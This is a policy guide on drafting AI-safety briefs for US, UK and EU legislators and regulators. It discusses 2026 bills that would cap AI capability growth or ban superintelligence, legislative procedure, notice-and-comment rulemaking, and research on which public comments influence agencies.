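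Liability suits a regulator that knows less than the companies do, because nobody has to predict which precaution will matter. It works well for data thefts and failed systems but badly for catastrophes, because a company cannot pay more than it has. If a developer worth $5 billion causes $50 billion of damage, it bears at most a tenth of the loss, and its incentive to take care shrinks accordingly. Compulsory insurance would help with mid-sized losses, but it could not cover a disaster large enough to bankrupt the insurer too.

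### Limits on the growth of capabilities

The powers described so far mostly concern one model at a time. A growing group of researchers and employees worries more about how fast AI is developed, especially by AI systems that do the research needed to build their successors. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for "pacing" automated AI development. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use the term to mean controlling when AIs above a given level of capability are developed in a given place.

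The SAFE AI Act was the first federal bill to address this directly, according to Hashim and colleagues. Under the bill, the Commerce Department's testing centre could make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. The centre could also require a set level of meaningful human oversight, which would in effect forbid fully automated AI research. The draft lets the centre choose the numbers, which avoids fixing them too early but gives an agency one of the country's largest economic decisions.

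California's SB 27, which Senator Josh Becker introduced on December 7, specifies more of the mechanism. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes two limits that would start on April 1, 2027 and apply to developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

- A company could spend only a set percentage of its computing power on frontier research, which includes training, experiments and running AI agents.
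- For a set period after a model's weights last changed, the company could train it, test it, sell access to it or use it for safety and security work, but could not use it to automate frontier research.

The percentage cap is easier to check than a limit on capability, because a company can count chips, but it restricts research less than it appears to. Suppose a developer uses 60% of its computing power for research, the law allows 30%, and its total computing power doubles every year. Its research computing falls by half on the first day and returns to the old level a year later. The cap delays the developer by one year, and its research computing then grows as fast as before unless the state keeps lowering the percentage. The cap also gives companies a reason to buy more chips or relabel research as customer service.

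The waiting period delays the loop in which each model speeds up work on the next, without changing the total. Amodei has said that Anthropic will try a voluntary version, waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for capabilities research. Two weeks gives evaluators some time to find a problem before the model helps build its successor, but it would hardly slow a company that takes months to develop each generation. A drafter would also have to stop one large developer from renting a rival's new model during the wait.

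In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) expects good objections to the main provisions of SB 27 but endorses the bill anyway. A year earlier he would not have endorsed such a bill, because he feared officials would implement it badly. He changed his mind because he thinks self-improving AI could be less than a year away. Lifland and colleagues also support the bill, and disclose that they advised one of its co-sponsors. The case for urgency therefore rests heavily on that forecast. A legislator who doubts it could still support the duty to measure and report how much research AI systems do, which would cost little and would test the forecast.

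Opponents argue that an American limit would let China catch up. Lifland and colleagues answer that it would also slow Chinese developers, because the American models they distil would be less capable and there would be fewer advanced methods to steal. This is right, but it applies only to the part of China's progress that comes from American work. The more progress Chinese laboratories make on their own, the more an American limit needs an accompanying international agreement.

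SB 27 would need two-thirds of both houses to take effect in April 2027, because ordinary California statutes take effect the following January. Congress might also override it. The draft Great American AI Act would displace state laws on model development for three years and could conflict with some of the new California bills, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

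### Can a law prohibit superintelligence?

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and colleagues unveiled a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). In California, SB 11 would impose an outright moratorium, and KTVU says the accompanying package includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI (*California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills*, 2026).

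A ban needs a definition that a company can apply before it breaks the law. In a well-known 2014 definition, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. This is clear enough as a description but would be hard to apply as law. "Greatly" sets no measurable threshold, and "virtually all" lets a company point to some task that its model does badly. AI abilities are uneven enough that there may always be one. A court would also have to decide whether to compare the model with an average adult or the best specialist, and whether that person may use software.

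Vagueness is a problem for a ban on superintelligence, but timing is a worse one, because nobody can test a system for superintelligence until it exists, and by then the ban has failed.

Supporters of prohibition can fairly answer that laws can work without precise boundaries. American drug law lists forbidden substances and also covers chemicals "substantially similar" to them. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court was less concerned about that vagueness because prosecutors had to prove what the defendant knew. A statute could likewise forbid knowingly trying to build a superintelligent system. Several companies have announced that goal, so intent would not be hard to prove at first. But a company could remove the word "superintelligence" from its website and continue the same research, and prosecutors would then have to argue about what its engineers intended.

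An enforceable ban on superintelligence would have to restrict steps toward it that inspectors can measure at least roughly, such as training runs above a fixed size or AI research without human review. If the limits are set far above present practice, the ban may come too late, because better methods let a smaller run do more. Limits near present practice would stop medical and scientific work by systems that are nowhere near superintelligent. Supporters accept that loss because they think the alternative could be human extinction, while opponents think the danger is too speculative to justify it.

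Stanciuc reports that in September, senators in both parties expected none of the bills to move. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said Congress never acts until it has "a holy heck moment". A brief that asks for prohibition can still be useful to a sympathetic office if it names the measurable steps and proposes numbers for them, so that the office has a clause ready if such a moment comes.

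## How should a brief be written for a particular legislature?

A brief for a legislature should open with the requested action, identify the bill and clause, and go to someone who can act on it. The format is much the same in Washington, London and Brussels, but the readers have different powers, so a request that works in one legislature may be useless in another.

### The parts of the page

Most guides recommend one to three pages, in roughly this order:

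| Part | What goes in it | Why the reader needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | One sentence with the action, the bill and the deadline | Many readers stop there |
| Problem | What goes wrong now, in words a constituent would follow | The aide has to repeat it to the member |
| Evidence | Two or three findings, with their dates and sources | Opponents will check them |
| Recommended text | The clause or amendment itself | Few offices have anyone to write it |
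| Cost and administration | Who pays, and which body does the work | Committees ask before they agree |
| Objections | The other side's best arguments, with answers | Lobbyists will raise them within days |
| Contact | A named person who replies quickly | Negotiators may have only hours to settle a wording |

Almost all the guidance on writing these briefs is custom. Harvard Kennedy School's *Practitioner Insight* collects the opinions of people who read such papers as part of their jobs. Mike Firestone, from the Boston mayor's office, prefers about two pages, while Dan Koh, then at the US Department of Labor, wanted the question and the state of the debate in one page or less. Ann Hardman of the State Department warns against the academic habit of leaving the conclusion until the end. Nick Sinai, a former White House technology official, assumes that the reader has no context. All four worked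 for executives, who can usually decide alone, whereas a legislative aide has to persuade a member, who then has to persuade colleagues.

Researchers have run trials on a few questions, such as whether stories persuade legislators better than figures do, but advice on the page limit and the order of the parts seems to rest on experience alone. Putting the request first is still a safe choice, because an aide who reads only the first sentence will see it.

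The request to legislators deserves the most work. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that OpenAI emailed congressional offices in September 2026 urging them to "act now to pass foundational AI safety legislation", which gives an aide nothing to draft. A week later, Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies sent Senate leaders more specific requests, including compulsory audits by independent parties. Hashim reported that Anthropic went further and circulated a complete draft bill. Safety groups have good reason to write bills too, because whoever supplies the full text also supplies the definitions from which everyone else has to negotiate.

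Authors often leave the cost estimate until last. The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, finished estimating the cost of its model bill about a year after first publishing it, in the group's last normal week before closing, according to its *AI Policy Weekly #77*. A rough estimate takes ten minutes. For example, if a developer releases six covered models a year and each evaluation costs $2 million, the annual cost is $12 million. That is 0.06% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, but 2.4% for one at the $500 million threshold, so the author can expect the smaller company to complain and can prepare an answer.

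### The US Congress

Most bills die in committee, so anyone writing a brief for Congress should first work out which committee will get the bill. The Speaker refers House bills on the advice of the parliamentarian, a non-partisan official. A bill that creates a regulator in the Commerce Department would probably go to the Energy and Commerce Committee, and perhaps also to Science, Space, and Technology, which oversees federal work on technical standards. A liability clause could bring in the Judiciary Committee, and export controls belong to Foreign Affairs. The bill could stall in any of these extra committees, so an author who can get the same result without the liability clause may prefer to leave it for a separate bill.

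The committee chair, a member of the majority party, decides which bills get a hearing and a vote. The chair's counsel, a lawyer on the committee's staff, negotiates the text and works with the House's professional drafters. The drafters will rewrite any clause the brief proposes, so its meaning has to be clear enough for them to preserve in different words.

A bill that clears committee is still far from becoming law. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, including one that would impose audit and incident-reporting duties on developers of advanced AI, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Advocates therefore look for a bill that Congress has to pass anyway, usually the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets defence policy each year, or an appropriations bill, which funds the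 government.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) went to the chairs and the senior minority members of both Armed Services committees. Including the minority is sensible in an election year, since its senior member often becomes chair if control changes. Parks (2026), in *Jeffries wants NDAA to include ‘ironclad export control’ with Jensen Huang back*, reports that in November Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrats' choice for Speaker, wanted chip export controls in the same bill. A safety clause can also be added to the defence bill, but the negotiators usually want consent from the committees whose subjects it touches, so its author would still need to persuade Energy and Commerce.

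Appropriations bills suit smaller requests. House rules discourage putting new permanent law in a spending bill, but the bill can fund evaluators, and the committee's accompanying report can direct an agency to act. Offices generally collect requests for both kinds of bill in late winter and spring, but the timing of final passage is much less predictable. Fiscal year 2027 began on October 1, yet the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026) was still a draft awaiting a committee vote in mid-November.

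Any brief on frontier AI also has to take a position on pre-emption, the displacement of state law by federal law. One sentence is enough, for example "this section sets a minimum, and states may go further". If the brief omits it, counsel will ask, and may suspect that the author hoped to avoid the subject. Opponents of state rules have tried to pre-empt them through several bills. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to strike a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reports that Republicans were circulating similar language that November. The year's defence bill passed without it. In June 2026 a bipartisan House proposal offered three years' pre-emption as a compromise (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). By December none of the three leading frontier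 bills would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

The November 2026 elections changed who should receive a brief. Democrats won at least 258 House seats, the largest majority since 1992, according to PBS News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats* (2026). They also won at least 51 Senate seats, according to Scripps News' *Democrats win control of U.S. Senate, reclaiming majority from Republicans* (2026). On these minimum counts, Democrats would need nine Republican senators to reach the 60 votes required to end debate on most Senate bills. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so they would need 32 House Republicans and 16 Republican senators. A brief that appeals only to Democrats could win a hearing or a House vote, but it is unlikely to lead to a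 law.

The majority also gains the power to subpoena, and by late November lawmakers had announced enough plans to use it that *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) kept a running list. A brief can therefore ask a committee chair for something short of a bill, such as a demand for one developer's test records. It can also give aides useful questions that a lawmaker can ask without a subpoena. LaCasse reports that Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI sixteen questions about the July cyberattack on Hugging Face.

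House Democrats, led by Representatives Bill Foster and Ted Lieu, have also prepared for a select committee on AI. LaCasse expects resistance from Democrats on committees that already oversee AI. The Center for American Progress proposes a select committee drawn from both chambers, and says so in the title of its paper. But select committees usually cannot send a bill to the floor, so an author who wants a clause enacted would still need the standing committee.

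### The UK Parliament

The government controls most of the time in the House of Commons. Backbenchers, the MPs who are neither ministers nor opposition spokespeople, compete with hundreds of others for the thirteen Fridays a session when members' own bills take priority, and a single opponent can often block such a bill by talking until time runs out. In practice, a backbencher who introduces an AI safety bill in response to a brief may get to make a speech about it, but the bill is unlikely to become law.

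Some smaller requests achieve more than larger ones. A written question obliges a minister to reply, usually within days, and can establish whether the government has a policy. A backbench debate doesn't change the law, but a minister has to respond in public. Select committees, which scrutinise departments, take written evidence and make recommendations, to which the government normally responds within two months. Official guidance for Commons committees generally asks for no more than 3,000 words, in numbered paragraphs, with a summary at the start and material not already published elsewhere. An author therefore can't resubmit a published brief, and should answer the questions in the committee's call for evidence even if other questions seem better.

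To change the law, the author normally needs an amendment to a government bill on a related subject. In the Commons, the Speaker or a committee chair selects which amendments members debate, and a government with a majority can defeat any of them. The House of Lords is often the better place. Peers can debate every amendment tabled, many belong to no party, and no government has a majority there. The Commons can reverse a defeat, but that takes time, so a minister may offer a concession instead. A peer who knows the subject and will stay for a late vote can therefore be more useful than a dozen sympathetic MPs.

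Many amendments aren't meant to pass. A sponsor tables a "probing" amendment to get the minister to state the government's position on the record, then withdraws it. The brief should tell the member whether the clause is meant to probe or to pass, because that changes the speech they will give.

### The European Parliament

The European Commission proposes EU legislation, and the Parliament and the Council can then amend it. A Member of the European Parliament (MEP) cannot introduce legislation, so a brief on a subject that no Commission proposal covers should go to the Commission first.

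Once a proposal arrives, the responsible committee appoints a rapporteur, who drafts the Parliament's changes, and the other political groups appoint shadow rapporteurs to negotiate with the rapporteur. Individual MEPs can also table amendments in committee, and they tabled more than 3,000 to the AI Act. The rapporteur and shadows merge most of these into compromise texts, so an amendment matters mainly if one of them wants it included. The best time to reach the rapporteur's adviser is before the draft report appears. After the amendment deadline, a brief is more useful to a shadow who needs wording that two groups can accept.

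Negotiators from the Parliament and the Council then meet, with the Commission present, to agree a final text. The Parliament often gives up some amendments to save others, and a clause may be dropped because a few governments dislike it. An author should therefore brief ministries in national capitals as well as MEPs, and give the rapporteur a weaker version of the clause to fall back on.

### One requirement, written three times

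Take a rule that an independent evaluator must test a frontier model before its developer releases it. For counsel to the House Energy and Commerce Committee in January 2027, the brief might begin:

> Please include the attached section in the committee's frontier AI bill. It would bar a large developer from releasing a new frontier model until an evaluator assigned by the Commerce Department has tested it and filed a report. Developers would pay for the tests through a fee, and states could still set stricter rules. No federal statute requires independent testing before release. The administration reviews some models, but under rules it has not published. Six AI companies have agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors, but the agreement is not binding and does not specify what the auditors may see. In October 2026, three specialists reviewed Anthropic's internal risk report. They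 thought its conclusion was probably right but its evidence was inadequate, and they could read the report only because Anthropic let them.

For a British backbencher:

> We ask you to table the attached new clause to the [name] Bill at report stage. It would require companies to have their most powerful AI models independently tested before offering them in the UK. The government's AI Security Institute already tests some of these models, but it relies on the companies' cooperation. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies that build the most powerful models. The clause is a probing one, meant to get a minister to say when those rules will come. We attach a two-minute speech and a constituent's letter.

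For the adviser to an MEP who is a shadow rapporteur:

> Please table the attached amendment to Article 55(1)(a) of the AI Act before the committee's deadline. It adds these words after the provider's duty to evaluate a model with systemic risk: "and, before placing the model on the market, have it evaluated by an independent evaluator approved by the AI Office". The Code of Practice already asks for outside evaluation, but signing the Code is voluntary, and a signatory that searches for a qualified evaluator and finds none may go ahead without one. If the Council objects that evaluators are scarce, the fallback text overleaf lets the AI Office exempt one model at a time and requires it to publish its reasons.

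The first thing to change when adapting a brief for another legislature is the verb in its request. In London and Brussels, tabling an amendment means proposing it, while in Congress it means setting the matter aside, usually for good. An American reader could take a British request to table a clause as a request to kill it.

The version for counsel includes the fee and the line on state law because committees most often have to bargain over those two points in a bill. The British version omits the fee because a compulsory payment to a public body can count as a tax. Only a minister can ask the Commons to approve a tax, so a clause that raised one might never be debated. The British version also appeals to a manifesto promise, which would work well with a Labour MP and which an opposition member could use to criticise the government. It leaves out METR's review because a backbencher with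 two minutes to speak has no time to explain it.

The adviser in Brussels needs an article number and exact wording more than a description of the danger, because the Parliament's amendment forms show the old text beside the new. This version of the brief assumes that the Commission has proposed changes to Article 55, because MEPs can generally amend only the parts of a law that a proposal reopens.

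None of the three mentions the Hugging Face attack, though it is the most vivid evidence available. The attack happened during a company's own testing, so a rule about release would have applied too late to prevent it. If a brief cited it, an opponent would point that out, and the aide who had repeated the story to the member would not trust the next brief.

The most likely objection in all three places is that there aren't enough qualified evaluators. The American author can now cite two new California laws. According to LaCasse, one requires a state agency to designate "independent verification organizations" by January 2028, and the other sets up a register of AI auditors by January 2029. These laws only partly answer the objection, because the register could list very few auditors.

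### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) tried to do this in Congress for two years. It began in June 2023 with four volunteers who had no political experience, and never had more than ten full-time staff. In a 2025 fundraising appeal, *Please Donate to CAIP*, its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, reported 406 meetings with congressional offices. The group aimed to meet most of the aides responsible for AI for half an hour about once a quarter, and used panels on subjects such as AI and music to meet others.

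CAIP's main document was a model bill, the Responsible AI Act, published in April 2024. The bill called for compulsory private audits and a small federal office that could block a model if it found the audit unsatisfactory. In April 2025, with Republicans in control, CAIP revised it to rely more on private auditors and less on officials. Rewriting the bill for a new majority was shrewd, and authors now have to adjust in the other direction.

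Green-Lowe found that many aides had never heard that AI could cause a catastrophe, or had never heard the case put calmly. Talk of banning or pausing superintelligence research led to "blank stares and a rapid end to the meeting", whereas talk of compulsory audits led to return invitations and meetings with more senior staff. This lesson may be out of date, since senators have now introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence. Aides also often asked what some other group thought of the proposal, because offices prefer bills that can pass. They probably still want to know this, so whoever writes a brief should be able to name the supporters and opponents of a clause accurately, even when that is awkward.

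The results are harder to judge. Green-Lowe reported that three senior offices accepted CAIP's edits to their bills, but none of those bills passed. Outsiders cannot check his claim because he would not name the offices, which he said would breach Washington's norms. Several offices invited proposals for the annual defence and spending bills, and CAIP sent fifteen. It was also the only group listed as endorsing the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, a $5 million measure to help suppliers of synthetic DNA vet their customers. Green-Lowe was understandably dismayed that no other group had endorsed it, since an endorsement takes an advocacy group an afternoon and the lack of one suggests to an office that experts don't care.

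CAIP closed in 2025 for lack of money. Green-Lowe had warned that it would have to shut within 30 days, and blamed donors for underfunding advocacy. Former staff concede that it hired too quickly and put people in unsuitable jobs, and that two founding members left over disagreements about direction. Donors may have doubted the organisation rather than its method, and its closure doesn't show that either was wrong.

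### Too much research, or too few proposals?

In *An Activist View of AI Governance*, the index to a series of essays, Green-Lowe estimates that AI governance has three researchers for every advocate, and he thinks that ratio is backwards. In his view, most of the research is too abstract to help in a political fight, and the main obstacle to safety is developers' incentives, which people already understand well enough to act on. A paper has no effect if nobody takes it to an office. Green-Lowe began the series with a fundraising appeal for an advocacy group, so he had an interest in arguing for more advocates, though researchers who ask for more research have an interest too.

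Those who favour research reply that advocates without a settled proposal have little to offer after a successful meeting. Counsel who likes the idea of independent evaluation will then ask which tests the evaluator should run, what result should stop a release and who is qualified to judge it. If Cotra is right that the science of loss of control is still nascent, probably nobody can answer all of these questions yet. Advocacy can also do more harm than a paper nobody reads, because it can make the subject partisan or lock in a bad rule.

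Green-Lowe's greatest regret is a missed opportunity in spring 2023, when prominent warnings alarmed Congress. He argues that the safety movement wasted the moment because it had neither a concrete policy nor a network of advocates to press for one. The example supports both camps, because the movement would have needed papers to develop the policy and advocates to promote it.

Three serious federal bills and a company's draft are now in circulation, so proposals are less scarce and the case for more advocacy is stronger than when he made it. But these bills leave the hardest technical choices to agencies that don't exist yet, and somebody has to work those out. The shortage seems worst among people who work between research and advocacy, who can turn a finding into a clause, estimate its cost and answer counsel's questions the same afternoon. Counting researchers and advocates doesn't measure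 that shortage. A donor could learn more by asking each governance project it funds to finish with a draft clause, and paying a former committee counsel to grade the clauses.

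## How should a brief be written for a regulator?

A regulator needs statutory authority for every rule, whereas a legislator can support a clause because voters like it, without having to justify the vote. A US agency must also publish its reasons, answer significant criticism and defend the rule if somebody sues. A good brief gives the regulator's lawyers material for that defence. It usually takes the form of a public comment, so opponents can read it too.

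A brief for a regulator can ask only for what the regulator has legal authority to do. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that companies training models above 10²⁶ FLOP report to it every quarter, including on their safety tests. It relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government collect information from industry. The Act probably would not have let Commerce make developers hire independent testers, but Commerce could have asked them to report who ran each test. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal in January 2025, before Commerce had finished the rule.

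An agency's legal authority matters more since *Loper Bright* (2024), in which the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. Agencies increasingly ask in advance whether a court would accept their interpretation as the best one, according to AFP Foundation's *Ryan Mulvey on Loper's Impact on Rulemaking* (2026). The foundation favours less regulation, but its point follows directly from the ruling.

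US agencies must also respond to significant comments. Levin (2025) explains that courts long treated a failure to respond as one sign that a rule was arbitrary, until the Supreme Court described responding as a procedural duty about a decade ago. According to a guide from the law firm Cultural Heritage Partners (2026), leaving a significant point unanswered can be enough to void a rule, and agencies may drop a controversial part if they cannot write a legally sufficient answer in time. Broadly, a point is significant if accepting it would require the agency to change the rule. For example, an agency need not answer a comment that only says "This rule is too weak," but it must answer one that says "Section 4 of the Act requires an independent evaluator, and your rule lets the developer choose one."

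### Notice and comment, step by step

Most binding federal rules go through a procedure set by the Administrative Procedure Act and outlined in the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration* (2026).

1. The agency publishes a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. A preamble explains why the agency wants the rule, and the text follows.
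2. It opens a docket, an online file that holds the proposal, the agency's technical analyses and the comments. An author should read the analyses first, because an error in a cost estimate is easier to prove than an error of judgment.
3. The public usually has 30 to 90 days to comment, according to Environmental Data and Governance Initiative's *What Happens to a Public Comment After It Is Submitted*. The online comment box has a character limit, as Lawyers Defending American Democracy's *Public Commenting Tips* (2026) warns, so a long comment should go in as an attachment.
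4. Officials sort the comments, draft answers and decide what to change. Courts require the final rule to be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal. If a comment asks for something that the proposal never hinted at, the agency may have to start a new round before it can agree.
5. The agency publishes the final rule with its answers. Anyone the rule harms can then sue, but courts often refuse to hear an objection that nobody raised during the comment period.

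Supporters of a rule should comment as well, because the agency can cite their evidence when a company sues.

An agency can skip notice and comment for foreign affairs, contracts and general statements of policy, or if it finds "good cause", as the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program notes. Voluntary testing agreements with AI developers need no comment period, and neither do most export-control decisions. An author who wants to influence these decisions has to write to the officials directly. The Environmental Protection Network's *A Citizen's Guide to the Federal Regulatory Process* (2021), written by former Environmental Protection Agency staff, says that the public can still influence many decisions made without a rulemaking.

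An agency issues a request for information before it has proposed anything. It publishes questions and has no duty to answer the replies, but it has more options open than it will after a proposal. In February 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, asked for views on AI models whose weights anyone can download. It received more than 300 comments, and in July it recommended monitoring the risks instead of restricting such models. A reply should use the agency's question numbers and concentrate on the questions where the author has facts the agency lacks.

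### Consultations in Brussels and London

*No Further Comment* (Balla and Bunea, 2026) reports that in 2016 the European Commission greatly expanded opportunities for the public to participate while policies are still taking shape. The Commission now usually invites online feedback on draft rules, typically for four weeks when the rules implement an existing law. It normally summarises the feedback, but no general EU law requires it to answer each significant point, and an outsider whose comment it ignored would struggle to challenge this in court.

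For frontier models, the Commission's AI Office used a process closer to a drafting committee. After a consultation in summer 2024, it invited nearly 1,000 participants into four working groups to help write the Code of Practice under the AI Act. Independent experts chaired the groups, published three drafts and took written feedback on each. Participants had about two weeks to respond to the first draft, so an organisation with wording ready had a large advantage over one still forming a view. Model providers also had separate workshops with the chairs, and campaign groups complained that this was privileged access. Even if the chairs needed to learn what developers could actually do, the Commission could have published what the companies told them.

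A UK department usually publishes its proposals with a list of numbered questions. Courts have held that when a public body consults, it must do so while the policy is still open, give people enough information and time to reply properly, and genuinely consider the answers. The government's March 2023 white paper on AI regulation drew more than 400 written responses, and ministers replied in February 2024. Officials generally sort answers by question, so a point placed under the wrong number may go to someone who isn't working on that issue.

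British consultations rarely require evidence for a claim. *A thematic analysis of tobacco industry responses to the Scottish Government's consultation* recommends making references compulsory, so that officials can check facts and see when industry paid for the research. An AI safety group can include references voluntarily and also disclose its funders.

### Who brings evidence to AI regulators?

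*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) measured what commenters cite when a US agency asks about AI. The researchers searched the Federal Register for terms such as "frontier model" and kept 40 dockets from 10 agencies that were strongly related to AI and had led to an official response, such as guidance or a report. Of 13,698 comments, they excluded 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, along with copies from mass campaigns and some other material, leaving 2,664.

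Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then extracted the citations. On comments that the researchers had marked by hand, about four-fifths of the citations it extracted were correct, and it found 81% to 90% of those they had marked. The researchers used text rules and searches of academic databases to sort most of the sources into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites. Claude Opus 5 looked up the rest, and people classified those it could not classify with confidence.

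The table gives each group's rate of citation relative to businesses, for comments of equal length. A typical business comment had about four citations.

| Commenter | All sources | Research articles | Government documents | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 | 8.2 | 1.6* | 1.2* |
| Civil society groups | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 | 3.4 | 2.8* |
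| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 | 1.1* | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

*Not reliably different from businesses.

Businesses relied mostly on websites, and their trade associations supplied more of the law. Tran and colleagues suggest that the two divide the labour.

The researchers expected businesses to cite themselves more than other groups did, as earlier work on food companies had found, but they found no reliable difference between groups. More than half of the 779 commenters cited their own organisation's work at least once. Thirty-eight commenters produced 55% of all self-citations, and of those 38, 13 were civil society groups and 10 were businesses. Tran and colleagues write that businesses refer to their own research most often, but in their own table, about 16% of the research that businesses cited was their own, compared with 40% for universities.

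Preprints, papers that have not yet passed peer review, made up 42% of research citations, and their share did not differ reliably between groups. A safety group therefore doesn't need to avoid citing them, but it should label them as preprints.

Tran and colleagues interpret these habits using a distinction from the political scientist Roger Pielke. An issue advocate uses evidence to narrow the reader's choice to one policy, while an honest broker sets out the range of policies that the evidence could support. They classify businesses as issue advocates and civil society groups as honest brokers because civil society groups cite more of every kind of source. This classification goes further than their data allow, because they did not record which policies each comment recommended, and a campaign group can cite many varied sources in support of a single ban.

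The study has other limits, most of which it acknowledges. It did not examine how commenters used their citations, so a source that a comment attacks counts the same as one it endorses. "Website" can mean a company's detailed technical report or a blog post. The study also could not measure whether any citation influenced an official, since many of the dockets have not led to a regulation.

Any brief that asks for something is advocacy, but an agency has to consider reasonable alternatives and explain why it rejected them. A comment that assesses those alternatives fairly saves officials work, even if it ends by recommending one.

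### Do comments change rules?

Agencies acknowledge far more comments than they act on. Tran and colleagues report that Alexander Love studied 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 and found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations of comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, especially those from well-resourced groups. According to Love, they do this to build a record that will stand up in court while keeping their freedom to decide. An author whose comment is cited in a final rule should therefore check whether the binding text changed before claiming to have influenced it.

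Results from a larger dataset are compatible with Love's, though they look more encouraging at first. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) used AI models to link 42.3 million comments to the rules of 44 agencies. Where agencies rewrote a provision, they took up the wording of 11% of the linked comments directly and the substance of another 12% in different words. For provisions that agencies added, the figures were 26% and 32%. But these rates cover only text that changed. In dockets with both a proposal and a final rule, agencies kept about 49% of proposed provisions, dropped 43% and rewrote only 8%. Matching words also don't prove influence, because an agency may have planned the change anyway.

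A regulator is more likely to grant some kinds of request than others. *When Will They Listen?*, a study published by the Mercatus Center, found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues that commenters raised about economically important rules. Requests to clarify wording succeeded more than half the time, and substantive requests succeeded significantly less often. Legal objections drew the most detailed answers but rarely changed the policy. A clarification can still have a large effect. For example, if a proposed rule calls for an "independent" evaluator without defining the word, adding a definition could determine who may do the work.

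In a survey by Rachel Topazian and colleagues, 115 former EPA regulators valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations, according to Tran and colleagues. Meyer, Boxer and colleagues (2026), in *How can academic researchers more effectively contribute to environmental toxicology and health*, add testimony to that list. Those are stated preferences from one agency, and people tend to describe their own decisions as more rational than they were. Meyer and colleagues also warn that systematic reviews used by policymakers often keep only about 5% of the papers they find, because the rest fail criteria that academics often don't know about. An author should look for an agency's evidence standards before choosing which studies to cite.

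Early studies found little sign that companies had disproportionate influence. Later work by Susan Webb Yackee and colleagues, with more data, found that agencies respond to both the number and the content of comments, and that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. If companies win more while citing less, citations are probably not the source of their advantage. Companies know their own costs, can afford to sue, and often speak to officials before a proposal appears. A safety group can match only some of this, mainly by meeting officials early and bringing them facts they cannot get from a company.

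The quality of a comment may matter more to a regulator than the political rank of the person who signs it. *Why Comment?* (Kinnard, 2026) examined comments from members of Congress on financial rules proposed between 2010 and 2022. The Securities and Exchange Commission was more responsive to better comments, but no more responsive to committee chairs or majority members than to others. A safety group that persuades a member to write should therefore also help with the evidence.

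Mass campaigns, in which supporters send copies of one text, seem to have little influence. Balla, Beck and colleagues' *Lost in the Flood?* compared 1,049 campaigns on 22 EPA rules with a sample of other comments. The agency responded to the vast majority, but its final rules did not consistently match what the campaigns wanted. There are exceptions. In 2014 the Federal Communications Commission proposed to let internet providers sell faster access, then changed course in line with most of the comments. Officials can also use the numbers as political cover, as E&E News' *Inside the oil industry's efforts to sway regulatory comment periods* points out. Gina McCarthy, then head of the EPA, told the Senate in 2015 that 87.1% of more than one million comments supported her water rule. A group that can afford either 10,000 form letters or one good cost estimate should normally choose the estimate.

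### Capture by information

Regulatory capture occurs when regulated companies steer the rules to their own benefit. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner described a form she called information capture, in which well-resourced participants gain an advantage over everybody else by submitting large volumes of technical material. Holm and Goodwin (2025), in *Beyond Notice-and-Comment*, describe research in which organised interests sent massive comments apparently aimed at "packing the record" for later lawsuits. *Good Cause for Goodness' Sake* blames the courts for expanding the notice-and-comment procedure until it drained agencies and favoured those who could afford to take part.

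Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone produce information capture in AI policy, since businesses supplied less evidence than most other groups. But they compared comments of equal length, and Wagner's concern is largely about volume. Spangher and colleagues think their data confirm her theory, because 63% of industry's claims concerned costs and other economic effects, which agencies have to address. But one would also expect companies to focus on costs simply because they have to pay them. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues that showing a rule matches one group's preferences is not enough to establish capture. Neither study measured whether companies controlled an outcome.

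Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue more specifically that the AI safety field's technical claims about safety can redirect oversight towards voluntary standards that favour AI companies. The White House accord fits that description quite well, since nobody can enforce its promise of outside audits. The criticism applies poorly to a legal duty to accept an evaluator that the company did not choose, because such a duty takes discretion away from the company.

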